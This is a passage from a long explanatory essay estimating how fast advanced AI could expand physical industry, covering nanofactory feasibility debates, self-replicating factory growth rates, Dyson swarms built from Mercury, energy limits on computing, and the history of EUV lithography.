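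The argument from biology is persuasive for soft machines in water. It is much weaker for stiff machines in a vacuum, where Drexler's most striking figures apply, because no living thing works that way. It also doesn't establish when such machines could be built.

titotal's essay argues that the testing would be long. At the rate of research in 2023 he guessed that nanofactories of Drexler's kind were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all. He gives diamond-like ones a 0 to 10 per cent chance of being possible, but puts the chance above 95 per cent that something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria is possible in some material. He also notes that in 1999 Yudkowsky expected molecular nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest.

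Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, replied that the relevant question was whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years, not how fast human research was moving. He guessed that the chance was about 50 per cent for some very powerful nanofactory and 5 per cent for a diamond-like one. Both men admitted that their numbers were guesses. They disagreed less about chemistry than about how long it would take to build an automated laboratory, which titotal thought would be more than a few years. Kokotajlo thought a year or two would be enough if a whole country cooperated and people did physical work for the AI.

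*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that an AI's first attempt would fail because no thoroughly measured parts exist for nanomachines. An engineer can design a complicated circuit board that works the first time because she buys chips whose behaviour others have already measured. The essay claims that an AI would need good laboratories and a series of failed prototypes, not that it could never build nanomachines.

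In a reply below the essay, Yudkowsky said people had told him in 2008 that even a superintelligence couldn't predict how proteins fold, and that AlphaFold, which is far from superintelligent, later did so for most proteins. He had expected only that a superintelligence could choose special proteins that fold predictably. His example is a good warning against calling a prediction impossible, but AlphaFold learned from decades of measured structures, and nobody has a comparable collection of mechanical reactions. Choosing easy cases is more promising. A designer who needs only nine tools can reject every reaction that is hard to compute. She would still have to measure the nine, but could then treat them much as the circuit designer treats her chips.

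### How hard each obstacle binds

Of the obstacles to a first machine, waiting matters least. A single molecular reaction takes far less than a millionth of a second, and the slow steps are ones like pumping out a vacuum chamber, which takes days. Drexler treats a molecular part as either intact or broken, with no gradual wear. If he is right, engineers could learn as much from watching a billion copies for a day as from watching one copy for a billion days, so they could test long-term reliability quickly. If some parts accumulate damage slowly, those would need long tests, as steel does.

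Manufacturing experience would matter mainly for reducing errors and showing that they are rare. Going from one self-copying arm to the 5 × 10¹⁵ in the one-kilogram example takes about 52 doublings, so output could grow quickly once copies worked. But each copy would have to be good enough to make another, and proving a low error rate takes many trials. To be 95 per cent sure that an operation fails less than once in three million times, a laboratory needs about nine million operations without a failure. At one operation a minute, that takes 17 years on one microscope, or about six days on a thousand. A superintelligence might need fewer trials if it worked out what causes the failures.

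Know-how is a moderate obstacle. Moriarty wrote that getting a good microscope tip takes a lot of time and patience, and that he had lost count of the experiments ruined when a molecule stuck permanently to the tip. Few laboratories have this skill. But the microscope already runs under computer control and records what it does, so an AI could practise on it, mostly without needing hands. The skills for the later stages would have to be learned on machines that don't exist yet.

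Errors in simulation are a bigger obstacle for the chemistry than for the mechanics. Wide design margins can cover errors in computing how a stiff gear turns, but they help less in predicting which bond will break. The two studies of the germanium tool show how much such predictions can differ. More thinking might also have helped with problems that nobody simulated. It was known in 2008 that diamond is harder than a microscope's tip, and a designer who had read everything about tips might have started with silicon.

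Physical experiments limit the pace most, because each generation of tools has to work before anyone can use it to build the next. Suppose there are five generations, and each takes 20 successive rounds of building and testing. That takes about two years at a week a round, and more than eight at a month a round. Extra microscopes would help only by reducing the number of successive rounds needed, which nobody knows. Drexler thinks disagreement about feasibility has held the field back, while Jones blames the difficulty of the science. If Drexler is right, much of the delay since 1992 was idle time of a kind that a large AI workforce could remove. About a decade ago, he and Phoenix thought ten years might be enough, given substantial money and agreement on the route. The field got neither, so their forecast remains untested.

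## Self-reproducing industry and the construction of megastructures

Factories can multiply without molecular arms. Steel mills already supply the steel for new steel mills, and machine tools cut the parts of other machine tools. Their numbers grow slowly because people have to run them, and workers can't be manufactured. If robots and AI did all the work, a group of factories could make everything it needed, including the robots, and use its whole output to build more factories.

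A stock of machines that doubles every T years grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t years. Yearly doubling gives about a thousand times as many machines in ten years and a million times as many in twenty. Economists usually state the growth rate g instead of T, and T = 0.69/g. When g is 1 per year, the stock doubles in a little over eight months.

The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would by itself dramatically raise the growth rate, because machines could then reproduce themselves. Automating research would speed this up, but might not be enough alone. So the premise that machines would quickly supply the physical capacity depends on machines that can do ordinary industrial work without people, not on brilliant new ideas.

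### From directed workers to robot factories

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describe how industry might come to reproduce itself. They expect it to start with AI directing human workers, who would wear cameras and microphones so that the AI could correct their technique and coordinate whole sites. They guess that this would raise physical output about tenfold, with a twofold gain from better workers, threefold from better-run firms and twofold from office workers moving into manual jobs. This gain would happen only once, because human efficiency has a limit.

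Robots would then replace the workers, and growth would start to compound. Davidson and Hadshar expect a large set of factories to copy itself collectively, with some making parts for the machines that others use, rather than any single robot copying itself. Later, the machines would shrink, because smaller machines can take in material faster for their weight and so copy themselves sooner. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill equate this last stage with atomically precise manufacturing.

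Davidson and Hadshar give two estimates of how long the robots would initially take to double using today's physical technology. One is based on American manufacturing, which in 2022 added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (they write "billions"). At that rate, it would take about two years to produce as much value as its buildings and equipment are worth. Labour accounts for very roughly half the cost of making equipment, but they expect running factories day and night to more than make up for that. Better management by AI might shorten the time by another factor of two to four, to a year or less.

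The other estimate is based on how soon a humanoid robot could earn back its price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours at twice the average pace would earn $240,000, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. But that price includes only a small part of the factory's cost, because the owners expect to recover it over perhaps ten years. If robots doubled every year, the owners would have to recover it in about one year. Building factories in weeks would also cost far more than building them in a year or two. These corrections lengthen the doubling time to one or two years, though cheap AI engineers and managers might bring it back to about one year.

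The note estimates the first doubling time as "on the order of a year" in its main text and "on the order of a few years" in an appendix. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. A weakness of both methods is that they count dollars. A factory that makes medicines adds a lot of value but can't make a lathe, so the average for all manufacturing may differ a good deal from the figure for the factories that make factories.

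They also assume that robots get cheaper as companies build more of them. From learning curves in other industries, they expect the number of robots to double one to five times before the cost halves and the growth rate doubles. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the first three doublings take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the next three nine months, and the endless series adds up to six years. The total would be two years if the growth rate doubled after every doubling, and ten years if it doubled after every five.

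Their range means that costs fall by 13 to 50 per cent with each doubling of output. Lafond and colleagues estimated a fall of 4 per cent for wartime military products, and at that rate costs would take 17 doublings to halve. The cost of mines, power stations and chip plants would also have to fall as fast as the cost of robots, which Davidson and Hadshar call a big uncertainty.

Physical limits would eventually stop the series of doublings. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could run about 10¹⁴ humanoid robots, a billion times as many as companies had made. With their fastest learning assumption, the number of robots would by then be doubling in less than a second, which is absurd, so they look to biology for a speed limit. Some bacteria double in hours but are probably too simple to build an industry. Fruit flies have brains, and their populations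 can double in days under ideal conditions. Rat populations, their more cautious example, can double in about six weeks. They conclude that robot numbers might eventually double in days or weeks.

Flies and rats eat food that other organisms have made, much as a robot factory might buy its steel and chips. Duckweed, a small floating plant, is a fairer comparison for an industry that supplied itself, because it grows from sunlight, air, water and dissolved minerals. It still doubles in a few days, though unlike such an industry it doesn't have to make motors.

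### What industries buy from one another

A better estimate would follow the steel, power and machinery through the whole economy. Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), does this in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) using input–output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed such tables in the 1930s and used them in 1945 to predict US steel demand in 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. The latest detailed US tables use 2017 data and cover 402 industries.

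With only one industry, the maximum growth rate would be

g = (1 − a − d)/k

For each dollar of output, a is the value of materials and services the industry uses up, d is the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, and k is the value of the buildings and equipment it needs. If a is 0.50, d is 0.08 and k is 0.80, the industry has 42 cents of each dollar left to build new capacity. It can then grow at a continuous rate of 0.525 a year and double in about 16 months. With about 400 industries, a, d and k each become a large table. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries can grow together.

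Binder's 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion* first models an economy in which data centres and robots costing $30,000 each replace the workers and nothing else changes. He finds a maximum growth rate of 0.59 a year if factories work as hard as they would in a national emergency, and 0.95 if they never stop. These rates give doubling times of 14 and 9 months. They already allow for poorer ores and for average waits of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Robots have little effect on the rates because making them takes up a small part of the economy. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much and factories run only as hard as they do now, the economy doubles in just over two years.

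He then removes what only human workers need, such as offices, payroll systems and lorry cabs. The maximum rate becomes 1.15 a year, a doubling time of about seven months. But that economy still burns oil, gas and coal. If solar panels supplied all its energy as electricity, the rate would fall to 0.48 and the doubling time would rise to about 17 months. The main reason is that a solar-powered electricity industry takes about 1.6 years to produce output worth as much as itself, compared with six weeks for oil and gas extraction.

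An actual economy couldn't start at these rates, because it makes too few machine tools and too many consumer goods. Binder simulates the changeover in *The AI Industrial Explosion* and finds that energy output, which he considers the best single measure of the economy's size, takes about four years to double for the first time and about two to double again. He assumes that living standards don't fall in the meantime. If people consumed half of what the automated economy produced, the doubling time in the economy's fast phase would rise from about a year to 20 months.

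Delays matter more as growth gets faster. *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows this with a simple model. Suppose that factories produce a times their own worth each year, and that each new factory starts work τ years after its builders begin. The growth rate is then the solution of

g = a e^(−gτ)

If factories produce their own worth every month (a = 12), their number doubles in three weeks without any construction delay and in nearly three months with a six-month delay. Making the factories twice as productive would shorten the doubling time with the delay only to about 2.2 months, while halving the delay would shorten it to two. Better designs therefore help less and less unless construction also gets quicker. Binder expects AI to remove the time spent on permits, but not the time needed for concrete to harden, furnace linings to cure or a new chip plant to raise its yield.

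### A solar grid that repays its energy in ten days

The machines in such an economy need energy, and building the equipment that supplies it also takes energy. An energy system's energy payback time is how long it takes to produce as much energy as it took to build. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. An economy that runs on such panels can't grow faster than one tenth per day, even if nothing else in it uses energy.

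Large solar plants today take about a year to generate the energy used to build them, mostly because manufacturers design them to last for decades. In an economy that doubles every few months, a panel that lasts 25 years is a tiny part of the total for nearly all its life. Binder therefore designed a system to last one year and use as little material as possible. The panel is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which robots unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. The film contains two light-absorbing layers, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick, made of perovskite, a family of crystals. Batteries store power for the night by rusting iron and turning the rust back into metal, and aluminium cables carry the power 1,000 km.

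Building this system takes about 0.90 megajoules for each watt it supplies on average. One watt delivers 86,400 joules a day, so the system takes 10.4 days to supply the energy used to build it. Nearly two-thirds of that energy goes into cables, pylons and power converters, and about a sixth into the panels. If every process used no more energy than thermodynamics requires, the system would take about three days to supply the energy used to build it.

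These figures leave out the factories that make the parts. One large pot for smelting aluminium takes 2.6 terajoules to build, and the aluminium it makes in a year takes 62 terajoules to produce, so the pot matches its own energy cost in about 15 days. If the pot runs for years, its own cost hardly matters, but if the economy doubles every two weeks, most pots are only a few weeks old and have made little aluminium. Adding up the factories gives

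1/g = 10.4 + 154g

where g is the growth rate per day. The solution is about 0.054, a doubling time of 13 days. The delays in building the grid and its factories raise it to 16 days. If moving materials between factories took up to twelve days at each step, it would still be about a month. With factories as expensive as today's, it would be 32 days even before counting delays.

Several parts of this design have never worked at scale. Perovskite panels of this kind have reached 28 per cent efficiency in laboratories, but companies don't yet mass-produce them. One battery catalyst has lasted hundreds of hours in tests, but the design needs it to last a year. Binder used an AI, Claude, to help design the system, size the factories and estimate how long each would take to build, so these are rough, untested estimates. His main conclusion is fairly robust to errors in them, because the doubling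 time would still be less than two months if the payback time and the factories' energy were both three times what he calculated.

But the calculation estimates only how fast energy supply could grow. Mining and smelting seem unlikely to be much slower, but Binder thinks that chips, robots and vehicles could plausibly limit growth more than energy does. Their growth is harder to estimate from first principles because they need longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing. So although energy supply would permit a doubling time of two weeks, the economy as a whole might grow much more slowly.

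### Objections and replies

Readers of the series argued mostly about chips. One thought that doubling output of the most advanced chips every year might be the main limit on growth. Binder (djbinder on the forum) replied that chip plants are too small a share of the equipment an economy needs for this to be the main limit, and that the economy could make up for long lead times by building a larger chip industry. The first reader answered that the limit might appear only after several doublings. Input–output tables can't settle this, because they record what a chip plant buys, not how many years its engineers take to learn to run it. Another commenter suggested that less advanced chips might be much easier to make in quantity.

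Some tasks may be hard to automate, but Binder replies that workers replaced by machines elsewhere can do them. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives only about a 3.6-fold increase in the same case, because it keeps the amount of human work on those tasks fixed. Binder's answer is weaker if the remaining jobs need rare skills that displaced workers, such as accountants, can't learn quickly.

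The supply of raw materials worries him less. Mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so even large increases in its cost barely slow growth. Oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold, and he expects solar and nuclear power to replace it. One reader calculated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the whole economy produces, but expected people to use less of both metals as prices rose. Electronics makers would have to find substitutes for much of the gold they use.

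Binder expects regulation to slow growth but not stop it, because some country would allow the robots and become far richer within a few years. A person who reposted the interview, published as *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), objects that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". That seems right, because the tables contain no information about politics. Another reader asked who would buy a car every other day. A commenter replied that governments could compete in arms races, which have no natural spending limit. Binder makes a similar point about countries reinvesting to keep up with rivals. Without such competition, people might prefer to stop long before they had built everything they could.

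Some readers thought Binder's estimate was too slow. One had estimated that a self-copying machine shop could double in about five weeks, with most of the gain in speed coming from making everything five times smaller. Many processes run about five times faster at that size, though heating and electric motors don't scale as well. Once a miniature economy had grown enough, it could build full-sized machines.

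### A cloud of collectors around the Sun

On Earth, growth at this speed would soon use up the land. People now use energy at a rate of about 18 terawatts, and Binder estimates that covering all land with his panels would supply about 6,000. Reaching that level from today's would take fewer than nine doublings, or about four months at two weeks each. The panels also need iodine and caesium, which would run short at about 100 terawatts unless engineers extracted iodine from seawater and found a design without caesium.

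Beyond that point, industry would need sunlight that misses the Earth. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced species might surround its star with an "artificial biosphere", which the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev later named a Dyson sphere, according to *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023). A rigid shell would be unstable, and no material could hold it up. A more practical design is a Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate collectors or mirrors orbiting the star. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) uses the name "Dyson limit" for the point at which energy demand equals the Sun's total output. That output is about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, or about 44 doublings of current demand.

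How long a swarm takes to build depends on its mass and on the energy needed to gather the material. *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008) concludes that building one as heavy as Jupiter would probably take much longer than 1,000 years. Pulling Jupiter apart against its own gravity takes more energy than the Sun gives out in a century, and the builders would need much of the swarm already in place to collect that energy. Smaller planets are far easier to take apart because their gravity is weaker.

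In their 2013 plan for colonising the universe, Armstrong and Sandberg proposed to take apart Mercury instead. Mercury is small, rich in metal and close to the Sun. Machines would mine it, turn the material into mirrors and launch them into orbit around the Sun, and the mirrors would send power back for more mining. The plan starts with one square kilometre of collectors and assumes that:

- collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch as useful power;
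- a tenth of that power goes into launching material, with electromagnetic guns or something similar, and the rest goes into mining and processing or is lost;
- half of Mercury's mass becomes collectors, and the rest becomes other equipment or waste;
- five years pass between mining the material and having it in orbit as working collectors.

With these numbers, they calculated that the machines would dismantle Mercury in 31 years, with most of the material leaving in the last four.

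Under these assumptions, each collector takes less than three days to deliver as much energy as was used to make and launch it. Sunlight at Mercury's distance carries about 9,100 watts per square metre, of which a collector delivers about 3,000. The collectors use half of Mercury's mass, which comes to about 4 kg per square metre when spread over a sphere the size of its orbit. The machines have to launch the other half too, so they launch about 8 kg for each square metre of collector. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 megajoules, and launching accounts for only a tenth of the energy used, so each square metre takes about 700 megajoules in all.

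Nearly all of the 31 years therefore comes from the five-year wait. Binder's formula for delays, with the same inputs, gives a doubling time of about eight and a half months and a total of 34 years, close to Armstrong and Sandberg's figure. Cutting the wait to one year shortens the total to about ten years. Keeping the five-year wait but making collectors that take ten times as much energy to produce lengthens it to about 57 years. The timetable thus depends more on how quickly machines can turn rock into working mirrors than on how much energy they use. Armstrong and Sandberg chose the five-year figure instead of deriving it from a design.

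### Two sums

The number of doublings is easier to estimate than their speed. Growing from 1,000 tonnes of machines to the mass of Mercury, 3.3 × 10²³ kg, is an increase by a factor of 3.3 × 10¹⁷, which takes about 58 doublings. The table compares this with other targets.

| Target | Mass | Doublings from 1,000 tonnes | Time at one a year | Time at one a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm of 100 g/m² film at Mercury's distance | 4 × 10²¹ kg | 52 | 52 years | 4.3 years |
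| Least mass of a Dyson sphere, in one space-colony plan | 10²² kg | 53 | 53 years | 4.4 years |
| Mercury | 3.3 × 10²³ kg | 58 | 58 years | 4.8 years |
| Jupiter-mass sphere | 2 × 10²⁷ kg | 71 | 71 years | 5.9 years |

The second row comes from *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021), which describes colonies doubling until they surround the Sun. The heaviest target has about 500,000 times the mass of the lightest but needs only 19 more doublings. The doubling time matters much more, since doubling monthly instead of yearly reaches any target mass in a twelfth of the time.

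Doublings measure only how fast machines could multiply if they had enough energy. The energy needed to take a planet apart is at least its gravitational binding energy, which for a ball of uniform density is

E = 3GM²/(5R)

Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity would take about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. The planet has a radius of 2,440 km and intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, so even perfect solar panels covering its surface would need about 330,000 years to collect that much energy. The Sun emits the same amount in about an hour and a quarter.

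The builders therefore have to put collectors in space early and use their energy to power the rest of the work. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, the swarm would catch more sunlight than Mercury after about 17 years, when machines would have removed only a tiny fraction of the planet. A Jupiter-mass sphere takes so long, despite needing only 13 more doublings than Mercury, because its builders would run short of energy long before they ran short of machines.

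### What the plan takes for granted

Armstrong and Sandberg aimed to show that known physics allows the project, and their calculation supports this. But they assume that machines on Mercury could make every part of themselves, which engineers call closure. The only industry known to achieve closure is the world economy as a whole, which has billions of tonnes of equipment. Binder's tables describe industries within that economy, so they don't show that a 1,000-tonne seed could achieve it. If even a millionth of the mass had to come from Earth, Earth would have to supply about 3 × 10¹⁷ kg, more than 150,000 years of the world's current steel output. Chips are very light, so Earth could supply them for the first few dozen doublings, but not for the last ones.

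The plan assumes that nothing goes wrong the first time, though first units usually have faults. A seed factory on Mercury would have to work at 430 °C by day and −180 °C by night, unless it were built at the poles or underground. Until the first factory can copy itself, any failure would delay the whole project by the time needed for repairs. A ten-year delay would make a 58-year project about a sixth longer but would triple the length of a five-year one. A superintelligence could test prototypes on Earth or the Moon, and could probably find many faults by simulation. But the most important test is whether the factory can build a complete copy that can build another, which takes at least two generations.

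The plan would also require launching material very quickly. If Mercury were dismantled at a constant rate over the final four years, launchers would have to send about 35 kg into space every second from every square metre of the surface. The ground would sink by more than half a kilometre a day. Much of the planet is a hot, partly liquid metal core, so the miners would soon be handling molten iron.

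Waste heat is a harder problem, because the planet can lose heat only by radiating it or sending it away with the cargo. Suppose the launchers are 90 per cent efficient, so an extra tenth of the lifting energy turns into heat on the ground, and all the processing happens in orbit. To radiate that much heat in four years, the surface would have to reach about 4,000 °C, well above the boiling point of iron. The launched material could carry the heat away if it left several hundred degrees hotter than it arrived at the launcher, but then the launchers would have to work at that temperature too.

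A lighter swarm avoids most of this. Collectors as thin as Binder's film, about 100 grams per square metre, could surround the Sun at Mercury's distance with a little over 1 per cent of the planet's mass. Launching that much in four years, with the same losses, would still heat Mercury's surface to about 1,360 °C. Launching it over 40 years would heat the surface to about 640 °C, roughly 200 degrees hotter than Mercury's midday. So even if the machines doubled every month, engineers might have to spread the launches over decades, unless they could build large radiators or launchers that lose far less energy.

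## Computers near the physical limits

Waste heat limits computers as well as mines on Mercury. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a machine must give off a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases a bit (a single 0 or 1). Before the erasure the bit could be in either of two states, and afterwards it can be in only one. The memory has become more orderly, so by the second law of thermodynamics its surroundings must become more disordered, which means they absorb heat. The minimum is

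E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature it comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested this with a tiny bead that a laser held in one of two positions, standing for 0 and 1. The slower they made the erasure, the closer the heat came to Landauer's value, and they needed tens of seconds to get near it. Cooling the computer doesn't help on Earth, because even a perfect refrigerator would use up the energy saved.

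Most of the figures in the table come from *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). The row for the B200, the data-centre chip Nvidia introduced after the H100, is calculated from its stated peak speed and power.

| Event | Energy (joules) | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at the limit | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 1 |
| Switching a logic gate, at best | 10⁻¹⁶ | 35,000 |
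| One 16-bit operation, B200 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 160 million |
| One 16-bit operation, H100 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 250 million |
| Fetching one bit from main memory | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 1.7 billion |

The minimum energy for a whole operation is higher than the limit for a single bit. A chip that multiplies two 16-bit numbers, keeps a 16-bit result and discards the inputs loses 16 bits, so its minimum is 16 times the single-bit limit. The B200 uses about ten million times that minimum.

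### How far ordinary transistors can go

A transistor that switched at the Landauer limit would be useless because heat would constantly flip it. A transistor holds its state behind an energy barrier E, and the chance that heat upsets a given switching event is roughly e^(−E/kT). The H100 has 80 billion transistors. If a tenth of them switch in each of its 1.8 billion cycles a second, it makes about 5 × 10²⁶ switches a year. Limiting it to one expected error a year would require a barrier of about 61 kT, nearly 90 times the Landauer limit. An ordinary transistor turns almost all of that energy into heat every time it switches.

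Wires probably waste more energy than transistors do. Charging a wire takes energy proportional to its length and to the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage from today's 0.7 volts to 0.2 would cut the energy about twelvefold. At still lower voltages, transistors leak so much current when they are off that the saving disappears.

Ho and colleagues combined plausible ranges for all these quantities. They estimate that ordinary silicon processors could become about 200 times as efficient as the H100, or about 130 times as efficient as the B200, with roughly a two-in-three chance that the true limit lies between 40 and 1,000 times the H100. The efficiency of graphics chips has doubled about every 2.7 years, and at that pace a 130-fold gain would take about 19 years.

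Measured in factors of ten, improvements to ordinary transistors can close a little under a third of the gap between today's chips and the physical minimum energy per operation. Chips would then still use about 75,000 times the minimum for a 16-bit operation.

### Computing without erasing

Closing the rest of the gap requires a machine that erases far fewer bits. Landauer considered a computer that never deletes anything, but he gave up on the idea because its records would soon fill its memory. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), his colleague Charles Bennett solved this problem in 1973. The computer runs the calculation forward, stores the answer, and then runs the calculation backward, which returns the rest of the memory to its starting state without erasing anything. This takes about twice as many steps and requires enough memory to hold the records in the meantime.

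The logic gates have to be able to run backward too. An ordinary AND gate gives 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so nobody can work out the input from the output. In a reversible gate each output comes from only one input. The circuits must also be adiabatic, meaning that they move charge gently enough to recover most of its energy, as *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) explains. An ordinary switch that charges a wire of capacitance C to voltage V loses ½CV² however fast it works. If the voltage instead rises gradually over a time τ, the loss is about

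(RC/τ) × CV²

where R is the resistance. Making τ ten times longer cuts the loss tenfold, but the circuit then does a tenth as much work, so its owner needs ten times as many circuits. That is a bad bargain today. Ho and colleagues reckon that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use only about $3,000 of electricity in five years.

Researchers have shown reversible circuits working since the 1990s, when Michael Frank built test systems at MIT (Science News, *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*). In 2025 the British start-up Vaire tested Ice River, a silicon chip with an on-board power supply that swings energy back and forth. By the company's figures, energy recovery cut the energy used by an adder on the chip by a factor of 1.41, or about 30 per cent, and that used by a simple array of capacitors by a factor of 1.77 (Quantum Zeitgeist, *Vaire A British Startup Validates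 Reversible Computing*). Vaire's chief technology officer told eeNews Europe that the team had deliberately kept the logic simple and spent most of its effort on the power supply. Nobody had independently checked the first results when Kahn (2025) wrote about them for Fortune.

Superconducting circuits have come much closer to the limit. In 2020 Christopher Ayala and colleagues at Yokohama National University reported a small adiabatic processor that used about 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules per junction switch. It works at 4.2 kelvin, where refrigerators need roughly a thousand watts to remove one watt of heat. Even including refrigeration, a switch uses about one-seventieth of the energy of the best silicon gate in the table. But the processor had only about 20,000 junctions, and nobody mass-produces such chips.

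### From the first EUV images to the first products

Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography shows how long a known principle can take to become a production tool. Chipmakers print circuits by projecting a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. Shorter wavelengths print finer details. Older deep-ultraviolet machines use light of 193 nanometres or more, while EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Hiroo Kinoshita, an engineer at the Japanese telephone company NTT, focused the first EUV images with a new kind of mirror and reported them in 1986 (SPIE's *Hiroo Kinoshita*). The first phones with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019.

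Much of the first decade was lost because few people believed in extreme ultraviolet lithography. Kinoshita's audience doubted him. According to VerWey (2024), in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, reviewers for the American government wrote the same year that silicon chips would never need features as small as 0.1 micrometres. American laboratories built early systems anyway, but the government stopped funding them in the mid-1990s, and Intel had to keep the researchers together.

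ASML, the Dutch company that is now the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, began its EUV programme in 1997. Jos Benschop, who started the programme, expected volume production by 2006, according to Hofman's *Making EUV* (2022). ASML shipped its first prototypes that year, and a laboratory in New York State made test chips with one in 2008. A pre-production machine reached Samsung in 2010, and volume production began nine years later.

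The light source caused much of the last delay. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors in place of lenses. The German company Zeiss learned to make the mirrors fairly early, though engineers had expected them to be the hardest part. Each mirror reflects only about 70 per cent of the light, so about 2 per cent is left after eleven reflections, and the source has to be very bright. It fires a laser at 50,000 droplets of tin a second, hitting each one twice, to create a glowing plasma. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that the sources delivered up to 11 watts in 2012 and about 250 in 2018–19. A machine prints 125 wafers an hour at 250 watts but would print only five or six at 11 watts, far too few to pay for itself.

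Chipmakers also needed defect-free masks (the plates that carry the pattern) and more sensitive resists, and then had to adapt their design software and factories to the new machine. Meanwhile, engineers had extended the use of DUV much further than expected, which made EUV less urgent. ASML estimates that a chip of the "7-nanometre" generation takes 34 lithography steps with DUV and nine with EUV.

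Better designers could have removed most of the years before 1997 and might have chosen EUV over rival methods sooner. An industry task force ranked it fourth in 1997. Simulation could have shortened the work on the light source. But tin debris builds up on the mirror that collects the light, and engineers had to run real machines for a long time to learn how to keep it clean. If superintelligent engineers had skipped the years before 1997 and halved the 22 years from then to 2019, EUV would still have taken about eleven years. Halving is a guess, but even cutting those 22 years by three-quarters would leave more than five.

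### Building the machine a second time

China is trying to build its own EUV machine now that ASML has shown it can be done. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a secret laboratory in Shenzhen where former ASML engineers completed a prototype in early 2025, partly with parts salvaged from older ASML machines. It produced EUV light but no working chips. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. The prototype still had not made any working chips by August 2026 (James, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, 2026).

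China's effort began in 2019, so it would reach its first working chips after nine to eleven years. ASML took eleven years from the start of its programme to the first test chips. Knowing that ASML had solved the problem has therefore saved less time than one might expect, although export controls have kept the Chinese team from buying parts that ASML can order. The Chinese team's main difficulty is the mirrors, which Zeiss takes months to make. Its laboratory also has about 100 recent graduates taking lithography parts apart and putting them back together, with a camera filming each desk to record the sort of know-how that Collins's laser builders could get only by visiting each other.

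In autumn 2026 the Chinese start-up Langdao Silex exhibited an EUV source, without switching it on, and claimed that it produces more than 15 watts. According to Tom's Hardware, the company probably measured this at the plasma, before the light loses much of its power on the way to the rest of the machine. The company expects to need three to five more years before it can sell the source. Even for the older DUV technology, China planned to make only about five of the more advanced immersion machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027 (The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026)), compared with the 130 a year that James gives for ASML. According to Stanciuc's *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (2026), one flagship Chinese model uses lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML.

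Chinese chipmakers get around part of the problem by printing each fine layer in several DUV exposures. Lithography expert Chris Mack says that three DUV exposures cost about as much as one EUV exposure, and that EUV is cheaper when it replaces four (*China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, Tom's Hardware). Each extra exposure also has to line up with the layers below, so more chips fail.

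### Months per wafer, years per factory

Making and testing a new chip design takes months even when all the machines exist. An advanced wafer spends roughly three months in the factory and goes through more than a thousand steps. These include about 70 rounds of lithography, each of which usually takes a little over a day, counting the steps around it. Packaging and testing add about a month. Even if designers needed no time to think, they could complete only about three rounds of designing, making and testing a year.

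Wafers spend much of that time queueing, because owners keep their very expensive machines busy. Factories already rush urgent wafers through in about half the usual time. In a nearly empty factory a wafer might take a month, which would allow perhaps eight rounds a year, but few companies could afford to keep a factory that empty. New factories take years to build. The Taiwanese company TSMC began building one in Arizona in April 2021 and started volume production there at the end of 2024. Its factory in Kumamoto, Japan, which makes less advanced chips, took about two years and eight months.

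AI already does some chip design work. In 2022 Nvidia reported that a learning system had designed adder circuits 25 per cent smaller than equally fast ones from the best commercial software. Google's AlphaChip arranges the blocks of a chip in hours, and Google says its layouts for one generation of its AI chips needed about 6 per cent less wire than its engineers' layouts. Other researchers dispute the original evidence that AlphaChip beat human experts and ordinary software.

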